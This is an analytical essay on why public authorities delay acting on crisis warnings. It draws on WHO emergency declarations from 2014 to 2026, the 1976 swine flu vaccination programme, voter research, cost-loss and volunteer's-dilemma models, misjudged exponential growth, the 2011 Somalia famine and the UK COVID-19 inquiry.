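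WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the outbreak had met the legal criteria in March, and that the five-month delay led to unnecessary illness and death. It says WHO hesitated partly because it had been retreating from active disease control, and the perceived overreaction to the 2009 swine flu had accelerated that retreat.

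The claim about March is a plausible reading of the law, because the virus had reached a second country by the end of the month. But many experts then expected the outbreak to fade, and the "Monitor" rating in the US playbook's worked example reflects that expectation. Both views can be right, because the legal criteria do not require a crisis to be likely. An outbreak that will probably fade can still pose a risk to other countries and potentially need a joint response.

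The rule also caused trouble in a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, when the evidence was much less ambiguous. In June 2019, days after Uganda confirmed that Ebola had crossed its border, WHO's Emergency Committee of outside experts met for the third time. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* reported that the committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but still found that it did not meet all three criteria. WHO made the declaration in July, after the virus reached a city of two million people. By then more than 1,600 people had died, and AP's *Ebola outbreak in Congo declared a global health emergency* noted that other experts thought the outbreak had long met the conditions.

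When COVID-19 emerged, the signal was ambiguous and the rule for declaring an emergency was unclear. When WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, some members thought that the outbreak in China already qualified. Others thought it was too early and objected that the regulations offered only a choice between an emergency and no emergency. The committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Over the next week, the number of reported cases rose from about 600 to nearly 8,000, and several countries outside China found spread between people. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same day. The new evidence had resolved the disagreement about the outbreak, but the objection to having only two options remained.

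### The "pandemic emergency" level

Amendments to the International Health Regulations added a higher level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*. The amendments grew out of the response to COVID-19, and Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with starting the process. They entered into force in most WHO member states on 19 September 2025. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, stresses that they give WHO no new powers.

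According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, a pandemic emergency is a public health emergency of international concern caused by a communicable disease that has already spread widely between and within several countries, or is at "high risk" of doing so. It must also exceed the capacity of those countries' health systems, or be at high risk of doing so. The remaining conditions concern serious social or economic disruption and the need for rapid, enhanced international action. This new alert level is meant to trigger closer cooperation between governments.

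The references to "high risk" are an improvement, because they let WHO act before hospitals are full. But nothing ties "high" to the costs and losses at stake. Under the cost-loss rule, a 14% chance of a pandemic could easily justify action, yet few people would call 14% a high risk. A committee that reads the phrase literally could therefore wait too long.

The first test of the new system came in May 2026, with an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by the Bundibugyo virus in the Congolese province of Ituri. Two travellers from the country had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda. PAHO (2026) reported no apparent link between the two cases and no known local transmission in Uganda. On 17 May, Tedros declared an international emergency but found that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

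He treated uncertainty as a reason to act. WHO acknowledged in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that nobody knew the true number of infections. But 8 of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and clusters of unexplained deaths suggested a much larger outbreak than officially reported. WHO also reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, and withdrew it after a further test came back negative, but the argument for a declaration did not depend on that case.

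The decision also clarified who may declare an emergency. UNCTAD describes convening the Emergency Committee as a requirement, but Tedros said in his remarks of 20 May (WHO, 2026) that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening the committee. He had consulted the health ministers of both countries and cited Article 12 of the regulations. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him about both levels, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

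| Outbreak | Situation at the declaration | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Nearly 1,000 deaths | Over four months from the first official announcement |
| Ebola, Congo, 2018–2019 | More than 1,600 deaths, with earlier cases in Uganda | Over 11 months from the first official announcement |
| COVID-19 | Nearly 8,000 reported cases | 30 days from the first public report |
| Bundibugyo virus disease, 2026 | 10 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths | 2 days from the first official announcement |

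These decisions used essentially the same three criteria, so the differences show how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. But not all of the differences reflect inconsistency. Responders had a vaccine in 2018, whereas WHO gave the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo virus as one reason for calling the 2026 event extraordinary. The two days measure only how quickly WHO decided. Health authorities had clearly detected the outbreak late, since there were already 80 suspected deaths.

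The new alarm level does not directly answer the committee's objection of January 2020. The committee had wanted a level below an international emergency, but the amendments added one above it, so a committee with the same evidence today would face the same yes-or-no choice about declaring an emergency. The new level could still help indirectly. WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm* notes that the 2020 declaration was the highest alarm then available in international law. Now that a higher one exists, officials may find it easier to declare an ordinary emergency early. The events of May 2026 are consistent with this, but they are a single case, and criticism of the delays in 2014 and 2019 could also explain why officials acted quickly.

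More levels can also give officials another boundary to argue about, and governments may ignore an ordinary emergency until WHO declares a pandemic emergency. Clearer criteria for each level would reduce both risks. When the World Health Assembly adopted its *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, it asked WHO to develop a risk assessment approach for these decisions and to review it regularly with member states.

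In its recommendations of 22 May 2026, WHO rated the risk as very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the wider region, and low for all other countries, and gave each group different advice. This kind of grading may be more useful than a single global label because a health minister can act on it more easily.

The early declaration did not contain the outbreak in Congo. According to WHO's August report, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Uganda controlled its own spread quickly and had detected no new cases since 16 July. But by November the epidemic had become the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, with more than 11,300 infections and 5,500 deaths. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* describes attacks on health workers, supply shortages, and staff who had reportedly not been paid since August.

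## The political cost of acting first

An official can have good evidence and a clear rule and still decide to wait, because acting may damage the official's own standing. British officials had this worry in March 2020, when they warned that a first use of the Civil Contingencies Act might look like an overreaction. The usual argument for why such worries cause delay runs as follows:

1. Early action has costs that everybody can see, such as closed schools or money spent on vaccine.
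2. If early action works, the harm never happens, so nobody sees the benefit.
3. If no crisis comes, people blame whoever raised the alarm. If a crisis comes and the response is late, many people share the blame.
4. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore wait for stronger evidence than the public interest requires.

### How blame moves the threshold

In the earlier cost-loss example, the threshold for acting was 1/20, or 5%, and an alarm meant a 14% chance of a crisis. Suppose the agency's head fears the blame for a false alarm so much that she gives the cost of acting six times its actual weight. Her threshold rises to 6/20, or 30%, so she ignores every alarm. Over 1,000 periods, the public loses 400 units instead of 194. Even if she applied the extra weight only when no crisis followed, her threshold would be 24%, and she would still not act.

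A much smaller bias would have the same effect, since any weight above 2.8 would make her ignore a 14% alarm. Even if she trusts the warning system completely, her inaction looks the same from the outside as that of an official who thinks crises are rarer. This makes blame avoidance hard to prove in a particular case, such as when bank regulators put off closing a failing bank.

However, fear of blame can also lower the threshold. An official who fears being blamed for missing a crisis might instead count the loss six times. Her threshold would then be 1/120, or 0.8%, and she would act on very weak evidence. The argument for waiting therefore depends on which kind of blame officials fear more.

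### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In early 1976, US officials feared blame for inaction more than blame for acting. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs their decisions from documents and interviews. That January, a swine flu virus infected recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Thirteen men fell ill, one of whom died, and as many as 500 probably caught the virus. Scientists associated this type of virus with the 1918 influenza pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans, but they found no spread beyond the camp.

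The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none told the others. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to use it. David Sencer, the director of CDC, then wrote a memo recommending vaccination for the whole population. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million.

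Those involved knew that a false alarm would make them look bad. A member of Sencer's staff expected accusations of "wasting public money" and "crying wolf", and one participant told Ford that he was in "a no-win position politically". They went ahead partly because failing to act before a pandemic would look worse. David Mathews, the health secretary, thought that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to spend money on. A senior government scientist warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

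This contradicts the claim that officials can expect to share the blame for delay. Blame is much easier to share when nobody has formally asked for a decision, but Sencer had made a written recommendation, which is probably why this case was different. His deadline was two weeks away because manufacturers needed to order eggs in which to grow the vaccine, and missing it would have been a decision traceable to a particular person. One of Ford's aides called the memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if the White House rejected it.

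Fear of blame was only part of the explanation. Several of the experts wanted to show the public the value of preventive medicine, and Mathews favoured the programme for its own sake. Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed people who already knew the outcome, which may have affected their memories of how likely a pandemic had seemed.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Nine states suspended their programmes, but laboratory tests soon cleared the vaccine. By 16 December, more than 40 million people had received it, and there was still no epidemic. Officials then stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. CDC's data suggested that vaccination raised the risk elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000. *Responding to Vaccine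 Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* gives a sevenfold increase, based on preliminary surveillance.

The blame fell on people who had acted. In February 1977, the new administration told Sencer it would replace him, partly because it thought swine flu had made him less effective, although he had also led CDC for more than ten years. Ford lost the election in November 1976, but the programme had hardly been an issue in the campaign. In the book's closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg take it for granted that Ford should not have been "out front".

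Making the vaccine was probably a reasonable bet, since $135 million was little to pay for protection against even a small chance of a severe pandemic. Giving it to tens of millions of people before the virus had spread is harder to defend. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC staff objected that a stockpile would be too slow, because the vaccine took two weeks to give protection and air travel could spread influenza faster than that. The objection was serious in March, but the programme still needed a condition for stopping. Paul O'Neill, a senior budget official, asked "So why decide twice?", expressing the White House's preference for settling everything at once.

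### The accusations after 2009

Another swine flu virus caused a real pandemic in 2009, and WHO was accused of overreacting because the disease was milder than many had feared. According to *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, critics charged that WHO had been overzealous in recommending vaccines and had needlessly exposed millions of healthy people to unknown side effects. The low death toll they cited was misleading because it included only laboratory-confirmed deaths, about 16,000 by February 2010, while estimates for earlier pandemics also include unconfirmed deaths.

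Following a plan did not protect WHO from criticism. Two Canadian doctors, quoted by Inside Story, blamed the fuss on its "rigid adherence to pre-existing pandemic plans". *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* supports their criticism of the plans. It reports that the plans helped with coordination but were designed for a severe pandemic, and that officials eventually set them aside because the response was hard to scale down.

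Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 programme, chaired an independent committee that reviewed WHO's response. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the committee found some shortcomings but no evidence of misconduct. In *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, Leung and Nicoll (2010) argue that people should judge such decisions by the best evidence available at the time. A committee with a year to work can do that, but it reaches its verdict long after the press has covered the decision.

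The public seems to have been more forgiving. *Public views of the UK media and government reaction* found that people in the UK generally supported their government's handling of the pandemic, and found little evidence that they thought it had overreacted. But officials may respond to prominent critics even when most people disagree with those critics. The perceived overreaction of 2009 reportedly contributed to WHO's hesitation over Ebola five years later.

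### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters value protection against harm that has not yet happened. They compared federal disaster spending with votes in US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election, they added up the previous three years' spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending, controlling for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election year, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

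Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that it gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Disaster damage had no significant effect either, so presidents apparently lost few votes over harm that they might have prevented.

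Preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49.4 million less damage over the next election cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total return at about $15 per dollar after including later years and allowing for interest and depreciation. This is an average for past projects, and the next project would probably return less if governments choose the most urgent ones first. The federal government nevertheless spent only $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

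Voters may care little about prevention, or they may rarely hear about it. A third possible explanation is that they prefer money paid to them directly. Healy and Malhotra found some support for this, since voters rewarded payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris.

Later research suggests that voters fail to reward disaster prevention because they lack information about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues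 also identified 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects, but the sample is small and some of the 11 followed a recent disaster.

Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study that concluded that people oppose this spending because they lack information or misunderstand its benefits, not because they lack experience with disasters.

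These findings are compatible with the county results, because Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters may never learn that a levee was strengthened. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the benefits of prevention are hard to see, but not that voters don't value them. An official who publicised the preparations and the losses they prevented might win some credit. However, none of this research directly tests how voters respond to activating a crisis plan, and building a levee is much less disruptive than closing schools on a warning that might be false.

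### Whether false alarms erode trust

Officials also have a public-spirited reason to fear false alarms, since people may ignore the next warning. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested this in a laboratory in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost far more. The rate of false alarms in the advice varied between groups.

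More false alarms made people less likely to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the false alarm rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. This suggests that officials can protect trust by stating how uncertain a warning is, without waiting until they are sure.

Repeated false alarms can do more damage outside the laboratory. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town in Washington state where an evacuation alarm had sounded falsely many times. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, and eventually nobody else came. The US government also lost public confidence after the 1976 programme, which affected people's willingness to seek vaccines. *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns* examines whether the 2009 pandemic had a similar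 effect in Italy. Few people at risk there accepted a later influenza vaccine, but the timing alone does not show that the pandemic was the cause.

An agency should consider lost trust when deciding whether to act, but only a large loss of trust justifies ignoring a good warning. In the running example, suppose that past false alarms make a fifth of the public ignore instructions, cutting the loss averted from 20 units to 16. The threshold for acting rises only from 5% to 6.25%. The loss averted would have to fall by nearly two-thirds from the original 20 units before the agency should ignore a 14% alarm.

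### Leaders who acted early in 2020

Early action is not always unpopular. Many leaders who locked down early against COVID-19 became more popular. New Zealand imposed a national lockdown on 25 March 2020, before its first recorded COVID-19 death. That October, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won the first single-party majority since the country adopted proportional representation in the 1990s.

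But leaders who acted late also gained support. Donald Trump's approval in Gallup's polls rose from 44% to 49% in March 2020, despite delays in testing and buying equipment. People often support whoever is in office at the start of a crisis, which political scientists call a *rally effect*. A rise in approval after early action is therefore poor evidence that voters were rewarding speed.

Bol, Giani, Blais and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support*, compared people in 15 western European countries who answered a survey just before their country locked down with people who answered just after. Those who answered afterwards were more likely to support the governing party and trusted the government more. Schraff (2021), in *Political Trust during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, used Dutch data to dispute that the lockdown caused the increase in trust. Trust was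 already rising before the lockdown, and once he allowed for that trend, trust followed the number of infections rather than the lockdown.

Neither study shows whether voters reward speed. Finding out would require comparing governments that faced similar outbreaks but acted at different times, and following their support after the initial rally faded. New Zealand's election offers some evidence that they do, because it came seven months later, but Ardern was popular for other reasons too, and the country's isolation made the virus easier to keep out.

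It is safer to conclude that voters will accept very disruptive measures when they can see the danger. In 2020, New Zealanders could watch hospitals elsewhere fill up and see what they had avoided. Americans in 1976 had no such comparison, because the swine flu virus did not spread anywhere. An official who acts early against a threat that appears in only one place faces much the same problem, because voters cannot see its effects elsewhere.

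### Waiting for someone else to act

Delay can also arise when several bodies could act and each hopes that another will. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose *n* actors face a crisis and any one of them can protect all by acting. Everyone gains *b* if somebody acts, but each one that acts loses *c*, which is less than *b*. Each would rather act than have nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

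If the actors are identical and cannot coordinate, each acts with some probability. Let *q* be the chance that a given actor does nothing. An actor who acts receives b − c. One who waits receives b unless all the others wait too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, the two choices must be equally good, so

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

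| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding actors therefore makes the group less likely to respond, because the drop in each actor's chance of acting outweighs the increase in their number. With ten actors and the costs of the running example (c/b = 0.05), the chance that nobody responds is about 4%, even when the crisis is certain. If fear of blame leads each actor to give the cost six times as much weight, that chance rises to 26%.

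These percentages are not forecasts, because real officials can talk to each other and differ in their powers and in what they risk by acting. The model also leaves out competition, which matters to AI developers because one that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals without removing the danger. But the model does show why it helps to name a responsible person in advance. If everyone knows who must respond, that person can't rely on anyone else to act, and the others can safely wait. The US government had not named such a person before Hurricane Katrina.

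Actors may also wait for information. Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale modelled this in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994). Each investor has some private evidence about whether conditions are good, and can either invest now to gain sooner or wait to learn from what others do. If few invest, the rest take this as bad news, even though some who held back may have had favourable evidence and were waiting too. Investment can then stop altogether, even when the investors' combined evidence would have shown that it was worthwhile.

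Health ministers who watch their neighbours during an outbreak are in a similar position. Each may take the others' inaction as a sign that the threat is small. In *Explaining the Homogeneous Diffusion of COVID-19 Nonpharmaceutical Interventions across Heterogeneous Countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg, Arora-Jonsson and colleagues (2020) found that when wealthy countries adopted school closures and other restrictions in early 2020, their governments were strongly influenced by how many other countries, especially nearby ones, had already done so. This is consistent with governments learning from each other, but also with their wanting political cover, since a minister is less likely to be blamed for a lockdown that the neighbours have imposed too. In either case, the first government to act makes the decision easier for the rest but runs the greatest risk of looking foolish.

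## Gradual onset and the cost of delay

A crisis with *gradual onset* builds in small steps. Unlike an earthquake, it has no obvious starting point, so someone has to pick a day to act, though each day looks much like the one before. A government that waits for its neighbours to act first loses little if the danger is stable, but a great deal if it is multiplying.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls such events *creeping crises*. It defines one as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space. Smaller incidents foreshadow the threat, attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities do too little about it. Examples in the paper include AIDS, antibiotic resistance and COVID-19. US politicians avoided talking about AIDS for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown health crisis only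 after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985.

When a crisis develops slowly, the authorities have more time to act, but they often don't use it. Boin and colleagues explain that each incident seems manageable, and dealing with one can make people lose interest in the threat behind it. A society may also recognise the threat but decide to live with it because many people depend on what causes it, such as cheap antibiotics.

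However, the theory is hard to test because the definition requires an inadequate response. A gradual threat that a government stopped early doesn't count as a creeping crisis, so a list of creeping crises can't show how often gradual onset leads to neglect.

### Slow, multiplying and hidden harm

Three patterns of growth are easy to confuse in the early weeks, when the reported numbers are small in all of them.

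| Pattern | Example | What a week's delay does | What helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows by steady amounts | A reservoir loses the same volume every week | Adds one more week's loss | A limit fixed in advance |
| Harm multiplies from a small base | A new virus spreads among people with no immunity | Multiplies the harm | Watching the growth rate as well as the total |
| Harm grows out of sight | People carry HIV for years without symptoms | Depends on growth that nobody is measuring | Testing and surveillance |

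A crisis can combine these patterns. In early 2020 the coronavirus was multiplying, and most countries were testing too little to see it.

A *shifting baseline* can delay action in all three. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. The same can happen over weeks. Suppose an official will act if infections rise by half in a single day. If infections double every three days, they rise by only 26% a day, so the official never acts, even though infections grow a thousandfold in a month. Comparing each day with a fixed reference point, such as the number of free hospital beds, avoids this mistake.

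### The arithmetic of delay

If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T).

The earlier figure of about five times as many infections, for a three-day doubling time and a week's delay, is 2^(7/3).

| Doubling time | One week's delay | Two weeks | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times as many | 25 times | 128 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 38 times |
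| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5 times | 11 times |

A small error in the doubling time therefore matters a great deal. An official who believes the doubling time is six days when it is three will expect a two-week delay to do only as much damage as a one-week delay actually does.

The delay between infection and illness makes waiting more dangerous. A hospital with 1,000 beds and 125 patients looks nearly empty, but if the number of patients doubles every three days, it will be full in nine days. If patients typically arrive nine days after infection, the people who will fill those beds have already caught the virus, and the hospital would fill even if all transmission stopped that day.

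### How badly people judge exponential growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria ran the classic experiment on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed participants a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value in the tenth. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half that.

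Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people extrapolated exponential growth as if the growth rate in the exponent were less than a fifth of its real value. With an error of that size, an epidemic that doubles every three days would seem to double every 15 days or more. A week's delay would then appear to raise infections by at most 38%, when it would really multiply them by five. They also found that showing people more data points did not improve their answers, which suggests that more frequent updates alone would not help a minister much.

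The way figures are presented affects how badly people underestimate exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found much smaller errors when growth was expressed as decreasing numbers. About a quarter of participants who saw these numbers gave the mathematically correct answer. A health ministry could use this method by reporting that one person in 64,000 is infected, then one in 32,000, then one in 16,000. Later experiments found that plotting data on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line, also reduces the error. A calculator is less useful. Cordes, Foltice and Langer's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that it solves only the arithmetic and leaves the conceptual misunderstanding.

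Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested the effect during a real epidemic. In the second half of March 2020, they asked Americans to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals.

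Two further experiments tested whether instruction helps. In one, three sentences warning that cases kept doubling every three days made people's estimates more accurate and raised their support for social distancing. In the other, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. Half first estimated the total at three-day intervals. Their final predictions were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. Knowing the doubling time was evidently not enough without working through the steps.

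The effects on support were statistically significant but the evidence was not overwhelming, with p-values of about 0.02. The participants were members of the public answering an online survey, whereas ministers have modellers to do the calculations for them. The experiments may therefore better explain why voters resist early measures than why governments delay them.

### Somalia, 2010–2012

The 2011 famine in Somalia shows that a long warning period does not guarantee early action. In August 2010 FEWS NET, an early-warning network funded by the US government, warned that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific Ocean, would probably bring poor rains to East Africa. The rains at the end of the year failed, and in March 2011 forecasters warned of localised famine in southern Somalia if the next rains failed too. Those rains also failed, and the United Nations declared a famine in two southern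 regions on 20 July 2011, 11 months after the first warning.

Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson (2013) later combined mortality surveys with a statistical model and estimated that about 258,000 more people died than expected in southern and central Somalia between October 2010 and April 2012. Roughly half of those who died were children under five. The expected death rate was already very high after two decades of conflict.

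By most accounts, around half of the victims had died before the declaration, partly because the criteria for declaring a famine include a high death rate. Under the international classification, an area is in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a region of a million people, that is 200 deaths a day, so a response that waits for the declaration starts only after many people have died.

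Donors had several reasons to wait. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, controlled most of the south, and US law prohibited material support for it. Aid agencies feared prosecution if the group seized or taxed their supplies. The World Food Programme had withdrawn from much of the south in January 2010 because of threats and demands for payment, and al-Shabaab then banned it. UN monitors had also alleged that much of the country's food aid was being diverted. A better forecast would not have solved these problems, which were unrelated to gradual onset.

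Al-Shabaab's control of territory and US legal restrictions do not fully explain the delay. Funding rose sharply after the famine declaration, although al-Shabaab still controlled most of the famine area. The United States also relaxed its legal restrictions only after the declaration, although it could have done so months earlier. The declaration gave donors a definite event to respond to, which a series of worsening forecasts had not. The delay was probably also due to malnutrition having become normal in Somalia at levels that would have caused alarm elsewhere.

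Food bought abroad can take months to reach a village, so donors who waited to see whether the spring rains came had already missed the chance to prevent many of the deaths. Waiting would have been reasonable if help could have arrived immediately. Some agencies now try to avoid acting too late by releasing funds based on a forecast.

### Britain in February and March 2020

Britain had weeks of warning, compared with months in Somalia, and its epidemic was growing much faster. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, the *Module 2 Report*, published on 20 November 2025, found that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". In her statement on the report, the chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that, in a reasonable worst case, the virus could infect up to 80% of the population. Yet Social Care Today's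 *Covid Inquiry* (2025) noted that government activity slowed during the February school holiday and that Boris Johnson chaired none of that month's COBR meetings.

Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the country had reported 590 cases and 10 deaths by the middle of March. He thought people had been unable to grasp how quickly such small numbers would become very large. By 23 March there were 6,650 confirmed cases, 11 times as many.

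The experts also underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. On 16 March the government's scientific panel, SAGE, thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days. By 23 March it estimated a doubling time of three to four days, based on the number of patients in intensive care. A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, and by 4 if they double every three and a half. This error was separate from the one in the psychology experiments, because even someone who extrapolates correctly will get the wrong answer if they start with the wrong doubling time.

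According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, limited testing hid the spread of the virus, and the health department's misleading assurances made matters worse. By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought, and that merely slowing the virus could leave hospitals overwhelmed. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March, and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It also thought that starting the advisory measures sooner might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary, because a milder measure can keep hospitals within their limits if it starts while an epidemic is still small.

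Reluctance to go first also contributed to the delay. BBC News reported the Inquiry's finding that Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread.

### The dispute over 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry's most widely reported claim was that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The figure came from a model by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London. They estimated that deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model's assumptions were right, the earlier lockdown could have prevented as few as 10,000 deaths or as many as 33,000.

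The Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026), criticised the executive summary for saying that modelling had "established" the figure, which overstated how certain it was. It also criticised the summary for attributing the whole effect to the lockdown. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial professor who gave the evidence, confirmed to the regulator that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about timing.

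In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that the word "established" was too definitive. He said that the paper had not made its treatment of the voluntary measures clear, and that the finding about timing rested on all of the evidence. A witness writing for allAfrica recalled that Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, thought the lockdown should have come three weeks earlier, while most witnesses favoured one week. The witnesses' agreement on an earlier lockdown is weaker evidence than it seems, because they knew how the epidemic had turned out and many had seen the same models.

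Other critics went further. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reported Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson's view that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. That is a fair criticism of the summary. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible", because a review of many studies had found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. But an average across places that locked down at different stages of their epidemics is a poor guide to how much difference one week made in England in mid-March. The low figure is a better argument against giving compulsory rules all the credit, but the regulator's correction already rules that out.

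Taking the whole set of measures a week earlier would probably have saved many thousands of lives, but the evidence does not show how many a compulsory lockdown alone would have saved.

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can be the right choice because it gives officials time to learn more. It makes most sense when people can repair the harm done in the meantime, when good evidence will arrive soon, and when the response would be hard to reverse. A city whose reservoir is slowly falling can often wait another week for a rain forecast.

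In the earlier cost-loss example, waiting a week for a second test was worthwhile unless the delay reduced the loss that action could avert by more than about a tenth. Exponential growth can cross that line abruptly. Suppose an uncontrolled epidemic would cause 100 units of harm, acting today would limit the harm to 1 unit, and each week of delay multiplies that remainder by five:

| When the agency acts | Harm that remains | Harm averted | Reduction caused by the latest week's delay |
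|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 99 | – |
| After one week | 5 | 95 | 4% |
| After two weeks | 25 | 75 | 21% |
| After three weeks | 100 | 0 | 100% |

An agency that receives its first alarm today has time to wait for the second test, but if the same alarm arrived a week later, the agency should act at once. Officials who have just waited a week without much damage may easily conclude that they can wait one more, which is another example of the shifting baseline.

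The delay caused by careful checking can therefore do more harm than the checking prevents. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial College modeller complained that the government's advisers had wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups. On 11 February 2020, his group published an estimate of how many infected people would die, but the official modelling committee did not report one in a consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. He put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, and at that rate infections multiply more than twentyfold in 19 days. He had an interest in defending his own group's work, and a second opinion can catch a serious mistake. But the committee could have passed on the first estimate, with a warning about its uncertainty, while the other groups finished theirs.

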